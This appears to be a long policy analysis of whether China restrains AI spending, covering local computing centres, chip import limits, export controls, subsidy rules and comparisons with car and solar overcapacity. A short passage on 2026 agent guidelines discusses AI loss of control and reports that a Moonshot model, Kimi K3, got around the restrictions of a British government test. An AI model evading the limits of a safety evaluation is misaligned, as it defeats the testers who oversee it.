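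This is a serious reply to Sheng's complaint about waste, but the benefits it describes come only from computing that people use. A government could accept the argument and still cancel a county centre whose chips sit idle. The argument also leaves out possible harm. A company whose AI system escaped human control would not bear most of the damage, just as it does not collect most of the benefit. If that danger is large, companies could be spending too much on the most advanced systems even while the country spends too little on ordinary ones.

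The Caixin argument attributes China's lag to export controls, cautious investors, cheap labour and weak demand at home. All of these could keep spending down without any decision by Beijing to restrain AI.

### What a fair comparison would need

Rising spending does not rule out restraint, because spending might have risen faster without the warnings. To detect restraint, a researcher needs to estimate what spending would have been if Xi and the ministries had said nothing.

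Forecasts are a poor guide to what China would have spent on AI without the warnings. In August 2025, a month after Xi's question, analysts at Bank of America thought Chinese AI investment might reach 700 billion yuan that year, according to The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. Rhodium's figures imply about 460 billion for the companies it surveyed. The gap of 240 billion yuan is weak evidence that the warning reduced spending, because the Bank of America estimate probably covers more investors than Rhodium's does. Spending in 2026, by contrast, is likely to exceed Goldman's forecast. Neither bank was trying to predict spending without the warnings.

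The company totals also omit the main target of the warnings, local governments and their companies, because Rhodium and Moody's count technology and telecoms firms. If every county had cancelled its computing centre in August 2025, Rhodium's total might still have doubled. The national capacity figure should include local centres, but it doesn't separate them from private ones.

A better test would count local-government and private projects separately, before and after July 2025. It should count new approvals, since data centres that open now reflect older decisions, and measure them in chips or megawatts, since hardware prices have changed. The usual method subtracts the change in private projects from the change in local-government projects, assuming both would otherwise have grown alike.

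Redirection can make this method badly misleading. Suppose each group starts 100 equal-sized projects in the year before the warning. In the year after, local governments start 70 and private companies start 140. Local projects fell by 30 and private projects rose by 40, so the method would suggest that the warning prevented 70 local projects. But perhaps private companies would have started only 110 without the warning, and the other 30 used chips and land that local governments gave up.

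| | Local projects | Private projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the warning | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Year after, with the warning | 70 | 140 | 210 |
| Year after, had there been no warning | 100 | 110 | 210 |

In this example, the warning moves 30 projects and prevents none. The researcher therefore has to estimate how many projects there would have been in total without the warning, as well as the gap between the two groups.

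Chip supply complicates that estimate. Rhodium says Tencent's spending fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. In 2026 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC supplied more, and Nvidia's H200 chips became easier to get. The companies' surge in spending might therefore have been larger without the warnings, or the warnings might have had no effect. A researcher could compare projects that used the same kinds of chips, to avoid mistaking a change in chip supply for a change in Beijing's policy.

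Money is another possible cause of any slowdown. The combined free cash flow (cash left after investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek's founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," according to Stan (2026) in *China's AI financing gap*. Stan also reports that revenue from the AI laboratories covers less than 8% of the companies' AI spending this year, and that Wright told The New York Times financing would "be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run.

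Local governments, by contrast, are short of money because their land revenue has halved. A poor city that cancelled a computing centre in 2026 may have listened to Xi or simply run out of money. The most useful comparison would be between cities with similar debts and similar access to chips, some inside the approved hubs and some outside. If approvals fell outside the hubs and rose by as much inside them, Beijing would be redirecting the money. If they fell outside with no matching rise anywhere else, the warnings would be restraining spending. The published totals cannot show which of these happened. They are good evidence that Beijing has not held back its largest companies by much, but very weak evidence about local projects.

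## The reasons Beijing gave when it did limit AI activity

Central authorities have limited AI activity repeatedly since 2023. The limits on foreign chips probably restrained spending the most, and reports attribute them to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. The limit that comes closest to being based on loss of control is a set of May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The guidelines cover how agents behave, so they would affect spending only indirectly, if at all.

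A limit is better evidence of motive than a speech, because a limit leaves somebody worse off. The table sorts the main limits by the reason given and by what they restricted. It also includes the planning agency's warning about humanoid robots, which restricted nothing at the time. The last column is a rough judgement of whether each measure made total AI spending or development in China lower than it would otherwise have been.

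| Measure | Main reason given | What it restricted | Did it lower the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of generative AI services, from August 2023 | Content control | Public release | Probably a little, through delay |
| Energy and occupancy conditions on data centres, 2024 | Energy and waste | Building | Perhaps in some cities |
| Pressure not to buy certain Nvidia chips, 2025 | Security | Hardware | Unclear |
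| Ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres, 2025 | Self-reliance, according to reports | Hardware | Yes for some projects, at least for a time |
| Warning about humanoid robots, November 2025 | Waste | Nothing yet | No sign of it |
| Import limits on Nvidia's H200 chip, 2026 | Self-reliance, according to reports | Hardware | Probably, within mainland China |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Several security risks, including loss of control | Behaviour of agents | Unclear, probably very little |
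| Rules on humanlike companion AI, July 2026 | Protection of users | Public release | Ended some products, for small sums |
| Draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, October 2026 | National security and misuse | Export | Not so far |

Officials cite self-reliance, energy and waste when they limit buying and building, which affects spending directly. They cite content, users' welfare and safety when they restrict what a company may release or what its product may do. These restrictions can also affect spending, but only by making a model less profitable. The reasons differ partly because the CAC and the economic ministries have different responsibilities.

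### Rules on what companies may release

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. The CAC issued them with six other bodies, including the NDRC. Before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The chatbot must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the state.

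The measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a model of any size before it has to register anything. The burden comes later, if testing and filtering delay the release. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so the process did not keep the market small. The measures also encourage companies to share computing power and use it more efficiently, which suggests the regulators did not see computing itself as the danger.

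Regulators still spend much of their time on content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes tougher enforcement this year to rules on labelling AI-made content and to new rules for particular sectors. Labelling a video costs very little and doesn't give anyone a reason to buy fewer chips.

The rules on companion AI, which the CAC issued in April 2026, had a more visible effect. They cover services that imitate human traits and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that the rules exclude customer-service bots and workplace assistants. A December 2025 draft shows the regulators' concerns more clearly. They wanted companies to watch for addiction and emotional dependence, and to have a person take over when a user talked of suicide.

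*Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that shortly before the rules took effect on 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would switch off customised agents in Doubao and Qwen, respectively. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested over their lost chat histories. Alibaba also planned to end Qwen's broader agent functions, which may have been more than the rules required.

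The companies may have had business reasons too. Doubao told users only that it was making a "product adjustment". In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), the internet commentator Liu Dingding suggested that the companies wanted both to comply and to invest less in products with limited commercial prospects. If Liu is right, the rules hastened a decision that the companies might have made anyway. The companies could use the freed chips for other customers, so their total spending may not have fallen.

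### Limits on foreign chips

In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed for China to comply with American export controls. Officials also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. StratNews Global's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centres To Use Domestic AI Chips* compares this pressure with China's earlier ban on using products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, in critical infrastructure.

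A broader order followed that autumn. Two sources told Reuters that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects further along, according to China Economic Review's article of the same title.

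The order covered a large part of the industry. Oninvest's *China has banned AI chips from overseas in state-supported data centers* reports Reuters' calculation that AI data-centre projects in China had attracted more than $100 billion in state money since 2021, and that most had received some state support. One of Reuters' sources said some projects had stopped before construction began, including one in the north-west that had planned to use Nvidia chips. This is direct evidence that the order restrained AI spending, although it comes from one unnamed person and the projects may have restarted with Chinese chips.

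A ban on foreign chips is an unreliable way to save money, because it can raise or lower spending depending on whether buyers can get enough Chinese chips. As an example with invented prices, suppose a data centre planned to buy 1,000 Nvidia chips at 100,000 yuan each, for 100 million yuan, and a Chinese chip costs 70,000 yuan and does half the work. If the centre can buy 2,000 Chinese chips, it gets the same computing for 140 million yuan, 40% more than it planned to spend. If it can find only 1,000, it spends 70 million yuan and gets half the computing.

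Beijing's handling of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, is the clearest case of officials holding back companies that wanted to buy. The United States eased its export rules for the H200 in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Zafar (2026) reported in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* that the total under discussion was about 200,000 chips, less than half of what the companies had requested.

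Deliveries to mainland China were much smaller. ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s by August, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had about that many, while some 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). For comparison, China's 52 largest computing centres held over 520,000 chips in June.

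How much spending the import limits prevented is less certain. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Nvidia must therefore have recorded most of the stored chips' sales in other quarters or not yet recorded them. If Chinese companies have already paid for them, the limits have left the chips unused but have not reduced spending.

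Companies can also spend the money abroad. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States is understood to have licensed up to 100,000 H200s for each company, and that most of that allowance must stay outside mainland China. A company that installs those chips in a foreign data centre spends as much as before, but China's own computing capacity grows more slowly. The H200 limits therefore probably restrained building in mainland China more than they restrained companies' total spending.

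Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. Kress did not explain why, so any shortage after that date could result from a decision by Nvidia, Washington or Beijing.

### Energy conditions and the robot warning

Of the measures in the table, the 2024 plan for greener data centres comes closest to a direct limit on building, because it sets an occupancy condition for large new centres. It also limits the electricity these centres may use on cooling and other overheads to 0.25 units for every unit that reaches the computers, or 0.2 in the national hubs.

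These conditions raise the cost of building in hot places and favour cool regions such as Inner Mongolia. They may have stopped some projects in cities with idle data centres. Any national effect was small compared with the growth in AI computing capacity. A company could usually meet the conditions by paying for better cooling or building further north.

The NDRC gave a purely economic reason for its warning about humanoid robots. On 27 November 2025 its spokesperson, Li Chao, warned of a bubble in the industry, where more than 150 companies were making very similar machines. Li said China had to keep these machines from flooding the market and squeezing out real research, according to Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025). eWeek's *China Warns Humanoid Robot Firms Over Product Duplication* adds that the number of companies was still rising and that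 many were start-ups or had come from other industries.

In the same briefing, Li promised faster research on core technologies, support for building training and testing facilities, and help in putting robots to use. The Party had just named the industry as one of six new drivers of growth. Li also promised rules on how companies enter and leave the market. Those rules could slow investment if they kept new makers out, but they could also move the same investment into fewer companies. Shares in UBTech, a leading maker that could gain from consolidation, rose more than 4% the next day. This suggests investors did not expect Beijing to shrink the industry, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

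### Draft export controls

The commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 16 October 2026, the day Xi visited Ulanqab. The draft would ban 14 more technologies from export and restrict another 26. Twenty-three of the 40 involve AI, 12 involve solar power and 5 involve biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government work.

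The commerce ministry said the proposed AI export controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, for example by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reports that officials and experts also wanted to protect core technologies and national security. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the proposal was part of routine management and aimed at no particular country.

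"Routine" describes the procedure better than the motive, because officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models since June. The commerce ministry led the talks, and the NDRC took part. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

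The draft is much milder than the strictest of those options. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, and companies could run their own computing centres abroad under simplified licences. Chinese developers would therefore still earn most of the foreign income that helps pay for training. Keeping the best models at home would have cost them far more. Exporters already have to register some transfers while they wait for the final rules, but this is mainly an administrative burden.

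### Rules on agents and loss of control

The CAC and other bodies issued the guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. Developers must get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data), manipulated algorithms and system weaknesses. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

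This counts as a safety measure here because it concerns agents that act against their users' wishes. But a company can meet these requirements, like those in the general safety texts, without training a smaller model. Complying would raise the cost of each product and might delay some releases.

The risk became more concrete that August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test. In September Beijing published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which pays more attention to agents. Law professor Wen Yuheng says in an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark. Companies that expect this may follow the framework before they have to.

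Other measures on agents openly promote their use. In June, officials designed a national standard that gives agents "digital ID cards", partly to cut costs and encourage businesses to adopt them, according to Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). In November, CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, led 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent in signing a voluntary pact on agents. The signatories promised eight measures, including stronger security and faster deployment in industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

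Ofonagoro (2026), in *China's Answer to AI Safety*, concludes that China does not appear ready to slow the development of powerful AI and is building rules to keep autonomous systems under control. The guidelines and the pact fit that description. When the head of the American company Anthropic called for slower progress in September, the Party-owned newspaper *Global Times* attacked the proposal as a "Cold War" tactic, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper does not make policy, but its attack would be awkward if leaders were preparing to slow Chinese AI for the same reason.

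### Whether the reasons given are the real ones

Several of these measures serve more than one aim, and officials may emphasise the one that is easiest to defend. A rule's exceptions can help identify which aim matters most, because a government that cares mainly about its stated aim should avoid exceptions that defeat it.

Saving energy does not appear to have been the main aim of the energy rules where they affected foreign chips. The Financial Times reported in March 2025 that NDRC officials were citing energy efficiency to discourage companies from buying Nvidia's H20. That November it reported that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. The discounts are weaker evidence about the NDRC because they came from local governments, but they show that those governments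 put support for Chinese chips ahead of saving energy.

The security complaint against Nvidia also does not fully explain why officials discouraged the use of its chips. If Chinese regulators believed that the chips could spy on their users or be shut down remotely, they had little reason to let ByteDance and Tencent import a stronger model a year later. They may have found ways to inspect the chips, or judged a small number safe enough. Both decisions make more sense if officials wanted to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, discouraging foreign chips in general but allowing some when Chinese ones could not meet demand.

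The export draft's exception for programming interfaces suggests that the government mainly wants to keep its technology, with misuse as a real but smaller concern. A foreign criminal could use a model through an interface to write malicious software, but not to copy the model or learn how its makers trained it. The company running the model could also watch for abuse and close the criminal's account.

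The companion rules pass the test more easily. Users rarely form emotional bonds with customer-service bots and workplace assistants, so exempting these products is consistent with protecting people from dependence. The exemption also spares the business uses that AI Plus promotes, so there is no need to choose between the two aims.

Someone who believes safety concerns restrain Chinese AI spending could argue that Beijing's real motive for the chip limits is fear of powerful AI. The H200 is useful for training advanced models, so it would be about the best chip to withhold if leaders wanted to slow that training without saying so. Self-reliance would also be a convenient cover, because it is popular at home and Beijing would not have to explain it abroad.

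But the government has made exceptions for companies that train advanced models. In July it allowed DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba, among others, to buy H200s, and analysts thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*. And if leaders wanted to slow training out of fear, they would have had as much reason to worry about the NDRC's cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips as about Nvidia's chips in Hong Kong.

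## Whether Beijing can make local governments stop

Beijing has made local governments withdraw some of the subsidies they used to attract companies, but there is little sign that these governments are building fewer computing centres. Several of the most detailed rules date from August and September 2026, so they have had little time to work.

The central government can close computing halls. In 2021 it turned against cryptocurrency mining, and within months Inner Mongolia and other provinces shut down halls of specialised computers, built there for the same cheap power that now attracts AI companies. Some miners carried on in secret, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that banned cryptocurrency trading still flourishes in grey markets. But compliance with a mining ban is simple to check, because any running mine breaks it. Compliance is harder to judge with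 AI, because Beijing wants more computing in total but fewer bad projects, and any mayor can argue that the local project is a good one.

### Permits and hubs

Planning officials influence new data centres mainly through project registration, energy reviews and grid connections. These requirements apply to private builders as well as local state companies. But local officials handle much of the paperwork, so county officials may be reviewing projects they invited.

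By one measure, steering has worked well. More than 80% of China's AI computing is now in the eight national hubs, according to *中国AI热潮，正把数据中心“搬”向草原* (AGI-Signal, 2026), an article on data centres moving to the grasslands. But three of the hubs cover the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where many data centres would have gone anyway. Steering also creates some waste. Guo reports that western China has 32.6% of the country's AI computing but, by market estimates, only 11% of the demand. Data from some regions takes 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is too slow for uses such as self-driving cars.

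The 2024 plan required cities with half-empty data centres to stop planning large new ones, but it has two gaps. A county can still build a smaller centre, and the plan measures occupancy by filled racks, which may hold idle servers. 赛格大道 describes a western computing park that used less than half of its computing capacity over a full year. The park nevertheless has a new hall for 100,000 Chinese chips, with less than a fifth of the racks filled.

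The NDRC has since tightened control over where large new data centres are built and is pushing inefficient ones to consolidate, 科技四少 reports. In July 2026 the NDRC and the energy agency also required developers to plan new data centres together with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026). The requirement favours windy and sunny regions but does not limit how much developers build there.

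A more promising condition is that a project must have orders before officials approve it. 证券时报's *智算中心“满载”与“闲置”并存 新一轮算网建设建立风控闭环* (2026) reports that officials are applying this condition in the latest round of building and bringing in specialist companies to run the centres. If officials had applied it strictly from the start, it would have prevented many of the centres that now stand idle. A city could still get round it by having another company it owns sign the order, so the condition works only if someone outside the city checks who the customer is and whether it can pay.

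### Subsidies and tax refunds

In August 2025 the NDRC promised common standards for attracting business, but they have been slow to arrive. In June 2026 the government still wanted ministries to speed up the lists of encouraged and forbidden practices, according to a Yicai headline. On 31 August Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that again called for clarifying the specific practices, as Xinhua reported in *李强：部署规范招商引资，强调优化营商环境、培育产业生态* (2026).

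The finance ministry moved faster on subsidies. On 21 August Vice-Minister Liao Min said that the ministry and others had set up a national negative list of subsidies that local governments may not give. Officials are to block new violations and deal with existing ones by type, according to Yicai's *财政部：今年将建立全国统一地方财政补贴负面清单管理机制* (2026). The list bans rewards tied to a company's output, revenue or invoices, according to 虎嗅网's *16万家企业“迁回”之后，地方政府拿什么抢项目？* (2026), an analysis of how local governments now compete for projects.

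These rewards can determine whether and where a company builds. 虎嗅网 gives the example of a factory that costs 5 billion yuan, earns 700 million a year for ten years and is worth 1 billion at the end. It returns about 8.6% a year. If the city adds 250 million yuan of rewards over the first few years, the return rises to 9.6%. A company that requires 9% would build there only with the city's money. An effective ban would therefore prevent some projects and move others.

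Fair-competition review is meant to catch such offers earlier. Since August 2024, national rules have required officials to check a new policy for unfair advantages before issuing it. But the department drafting the policy does much of the checking, and the local market regulator answers to the same local government. A city can also put the offer in a private agreement with the company, where outsiders are less likely to see it.

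Local governments have nevertheless repealed or changed 833 tax-related documents and contract terms that broke the rules, according to tax-authority figures reported by 虎嗅网. Nearly 160,000 companies that had registered elsewhere to collect improper rewards have moved their registration back to where they operate. They paid 16% more tax in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. This is the clearest evidence that Beijing can change what local governments do. But many of these companies had moved only their registered address, so the clean-up may have had little effect on what companies built. The 833 documents and terms are also a modest number for a country with about 2,800 counties and districts.

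Some of the subsidies encouraged fraud. 中金在线's *整治违规招商引资涉税乱象* (2026) describes more than a dozen companies with no factory, goods or workers. They invoiced billions of yuan in sales that existed only on paper, then collected illegal local rewards. The local government got impressive growth figures in return, so it had little reason to look closely at the companies.

Cities are now moving money from cash rewards to power lines, testing facilities and investment funds, 虎嗅网 reports. Some of this is evasion, but a power line that any company can use is also better public spending than a cheque to one company. Cheap power may also matter more to computing centres than cash. In another of 虎嗅网's examples, electricity that is 0.10 yuan cheaper per kilowatt-hour saves a centre 736 million yuan over ten years, almost three times the rewards in the factory example. If the subsidy ban works, it should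 therefore help places like Ulanqab and hurt counties without cheap power. The NDRC still supports at least one AI subsidy, as it has promised to continue computing vouchers.

### Guidance funds and bonds

The rules on guidance funds bind the governments that set them up. 虎嗅网 reports that new county funds now face strict limits. But a county can still put money into a city or provincial fund, or have one of its own companies invest directly. The limits also have little effect on existing funds, such as Jiujiang's, which still favours computing infrastructure.

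The finance ministry has more power over bonds, because it sets how much each province may borrow. But less than seven months before Xi asked his question, Document 52 had made it easier to finance computing equipment with special-purpose bonds. The central government could put local computing centres on the list of projects that may not use these bonds. It could also adopt Sheng's proposal to cut a region's bond quota when its chips are idle. Either step would be stronger evidence of restraint than another speech.

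Credit policy has continued to favour building. On 12 September 2026 the Bank of China and its partners promised at least 300 billion yuan of financial support for 100 or more major computing centres between 2026 and 2030, 证券时报 reports. The industry ministry and the central bank guided the programme. It could help Beijing choose between projects, since loans may be harder to get for centres outside it. But it also gives local officials a reason to want a centre, because the minimum figures work out to an average of 3 billion yuan each.

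### Pricing and competition law

Regulators enforce pricing rules against companies that sell too cheaply, so the rules only indirectly affect the local governments that paid for the extra capacity. In October 2025, the NDRC and the market regulator announced that, in industries with price wars, officials would estimate average costs, warn companies whose prices look unfair and then punish violations (Ouyang 2025, *Measures seek to curb disorderly price competition*).

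The law did not explain how to calculate cost, so the two agencies had to add detail eleven months later. Under the September 2026 notice, regulators should normally use the company's own cost of making the product. If they can't calculate it, they use the industry average and allow for prices somewhat below it, according to Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026). A company can exploit the first method by assigning some of its costs to another product.

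The notice covers industrial products, so it probably does not apply to rented computing. A price floor can protect efficient factories from reckless rivals, but it would work badly for computing because it doesn't create demand for idle chips. Some low-end chips already rent for less than a mostly idle centre spends to run them. If regulators made such a centre charge its full cost, it would lose the few customers it has.

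### Careers and audits

Xi's complaint about officials' view of political achievement addresses the cause of the problem, because the prospect of promotion gives officials a reason to launch projects. 赛格大道 reports that local governments still measure computing by money invested, racks and petaflops, while companies care about how many chip-hours they sell and what it costs to run a model. When the State Council discussed investment promotion in August, a researcher at the State Information Centre repeated the call for a "correct view of political achievement" in Xinhua's *国务院常务会议研究部署促进招商引资高质量发展* (2026). This slogan changes little if local governments still set their targets in petaflops. Chongqing adopted its target of 100,000 petaflops in June 2026, almost a year after Xi's question.

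Audits are more likely to frighten an official. At the same August meeting, the State Council approved revised rules for carrying out the audit law and asked for stricter follow-up when auditors find problems. Auditors can examine any local government or state company, but they usually arrive after the money has been spent, when the mayor may have moved to another city and the chips may be nearly worthless.

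Fear of an audit can still restrain officials before one takes place. Cheng found that strict audits had already made local governments hesitant about special-purpose bonds. Holding officials personally responsible for idle computing centres, even after they transfer to another post, would probably restrain them more than any of the pricing rules. It could also make them afraid to approve good projects, a risk Beijing may not want to accept in AI.

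### Results in electric cars

Beijing has campaigned against involution in cars for longer than in computing, and the results are mixed. The price war was at its worst in May 2025, when BYD, the largest maker of electric cars, cut the price of its small Seagull from 69,800 to 55,800 yuan. Carmakers had financed such cuts partly by paying suppliers late. In June, under government pressure, 17 carmakers promised to pay suppliers within 60 days.

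Fifteen months later, the industry ministry and the market regulator had to push carmakers again to pay small suppliers in cash within 60 days. Their notice also covers how carmakers accept deliveries, according to Yicai Global's *China Pushes Automakers to Pay SME Suppliers Within 60 Days*. This suggests that some companies had technically kept their promise while still delaying payment. Suppose a carmaker takes 45 days to accept a delivery, then pays 60 days later with a bill that the supplier can't cash for another 90 days. The supplier waits 195 days for its money, even though the carmaker can claim to have paid within 60.

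Battery suppliers faced the same tricks. In June 2026 two industry associations published common standards against slow acceptance checks and the misuse of such bills, and 11 leading battery makers backed them on the first day, according to Gasgoo's *Are battery payment delays coming to an end?* (2026). The campaign's spread to batteries is a sign that it has persisted, but also that the first promise had not solved the problem.

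Reports disagree about whether the price war has ended. Shu (2026), in *China's auto supply chain shifts from price wars to value competition*, says it is cooling as regulators act against malicious price cuts, which has eased the pressure on parts makers. Gasgoo (2026), in *"Golden September, Silver Ten" Vanishes*, published eight days earlier, asks how long the price war can last. Chinese consumers bought 459,000 cars in the first 11 days of October, 24% fewer than a year before, and falling sales give carmakers a reason to cut prices again.

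Carmakers may no longer be able to afford further price cuts. In July 2026 they earned only 1,500 yuan on a car that sold for 100,000 yuan, according to industry association figures in *Rising raw material costs hit Chinese carmakers’ profit margins, price war plans* (Ren, 2026). At that margin, a 2% price cut would turn the profit into a loss. Any easing of the price war could therefore be due as much to expensive materials as to regulators.

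The industry has also been slow to shrink. The consultancy AlixPartners counted 129 brands of electric and plug-in hybrid cars in 2024 and expected only 15 to be financially viable by 2030. Sorensen's *China Says It Has Too Much Competition* still describes dozens of electric brands in October 2026. "Dozens" is too vague to show how many have closed, but it is well above 15.

### Results in solar panels

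Solar manufacturers have more excess capacity. Sorensen reports that China is on course to make five to eight times as many panels as it is likely to need at home, and solar companies are going bust "in droves". Polysilicon, the purified material used to make most panels, shows how hard it is to turn an agreement into a working market.

In August 2026 eight leading polysilicon producers promised not to sell below a cost benchmark, even when bidding for contracts (Zhang, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*, 2026). The following week buyers made no new purchases (Willis, *China's polysilicon market halts as industry enters wait-and-see phase for price rebalancing*, 2026). On 11 October the producers met behind closed doors to discuss below-cost sales again, along with output cuts (*Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply*,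 2026). The meeting suggests that the August promise had not solved the problem.

Polysilicon cost about 35 yuan a kilogram in early July 2025 and more than 50 that autumn, after Beijing began to press the industry. By late November 2026 the price had fallen to 40.1 yuan, according to *China polysilicon spot trading thins amid steep futures discounts* (2026), so producers have kept only part of the early gain. Even 40.1 yuan may overstate the market's strength, because few buyers were paying it and contracts for later delivery were much cheaper.

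Buyers were patient because the stockpile was so large. China still had more than 560,000 tonnes of polysilicon in October, according to *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). At the rate implied by the November prices, that would make about 267 gigawatts of panels, nearly as much as the 277 gigawatts of solar power that China installed in 2024. Even if producers agree on a minimum price, they can't make customers buy while warehouses are full.

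In September Beijing turned to standards on energy use and cost accounting. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) describes this as an attempt to speed up consolidation. Energy standards may work better than promises, because an inspector can measure a factory's electricity use and close the factory if it fails the standard. But the standards could also favour newer factories, which would leave China with too much capacity in modern factories instead of old ones.

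Both industries are imperfect tests of whether local governments obey Beijing, because the payment promise and the price floor bind companies, while the warnings about computing are aimed mainly at officials. Local governments still affect these industries when they rescue failing factories, which keeps capacity open regardless of the pricing rules.

### Data centres since July 2025

There seems to be no official series for approvals and cancellations of data centres, so the best evidence is indirect.

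| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent computing centres in operation | Nearly 150 (November 2024) | More than 500 (June 2026) |
| Centres under construction or planned | Almost 400 (November 2024) | Nearly 400 (June 2026) |
| Data-centre contracts above 100 million yuan in public tenders | About 130 (January–July 2025) | More than 158 (January–July 2026) |

The earlier counts of centres come from Sheng and the later ones from official data in 赛格大道. The number of planned centres is the same at both dates, although about 350 centres opened in between. If those came from the original 400, local governments and companies must have added about as many new projects. Some of these would date from before Xi's question, and the two counts may define a centre differently. Even so, the unchanged number of planned centres is poor evidence of restraint.

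The tender figures fit the timing better, because almost all of the earlier period came before the *People's Daily* printed Xi's question. The number and value of large contracts both rose by more than 18%, according to an incomplete count in 钛媒体's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势*. Projects that use state money generally have to go to public tender, so this count should include local state companies that Rhodium's totals leave out. It also includes the state telecoms operators, and Beijing wants those operators to build more.

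An 18% rise is slower than the 103% rise that Rhodium projects for large companies' AI spending in 2026. The warnings may have held back some local projects, but falling land revenue and the shortage of good chips may have done so too. If local governments had obeyed a general order to stop, the count would probably have fallen.

The July 2026 reporting on towns is harder to reconcile with local obedience to Beijing. Chen found local officials welcoming data centres, and some experts worried that they would build too many. Shatian's planned 100 billion yuan park would cover about 9,000 acres on a barren island, and the town wants to finish it by 2030. Announcing a park this large does not mean it has been approved or financed, and much of it may never be built. But the officials who announced it, a year after Xi's complaint, evidently did not expect doing so to damage their careers. Jiashan's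 centre is better evidence of building, although it fits the central plan.

科技四少 reports that builders have abandoned some centres. The article describes this as the market clearing out a bubble and does not attribute it to an order from Beijing. A centre that runs out of money reduces spending as much as one that a ministry cancels, but its failure is not evidence of whether local officials obey Beijing.

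### Slow consolidation or stubborn incentives

The campaign may need more time. Guo says a computing centre usually takes two to three years to build, though some builders are faster, so many of the centres opening now were planned years ago. The subsidy list and the cost rules are only months old. Regulators also plan to keep going. In September 2026 the market regulator promised cost investigations and price inspections as part of its work to 2030, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026).

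The wider economy shows early signs of progress. Xinhua reports that factory-gate prices rose 0.4% in August 2026 after falling 0.7% in July. One month is weak evidence, though, and the statistics bureau credited part of the rise to demand from industrial upgrading. An NDRC official said the campaign was showing results but that irrational competition was still prominent in some industries. The official has an interest in reporting success, which makes the admission that the problem persists more believable.

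Sceptics think the same incentives will undermine each new rule. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission expects overcapacity to continue as long as Beijing puts growth targets ahead of market discipline. The share of industrial firms losing money has been rising for eight years and is 35% when private companies are excluded. Sorensen adds that managing the problem doesn't fix it, because Chinese households still can't buy enough of what the factories make.

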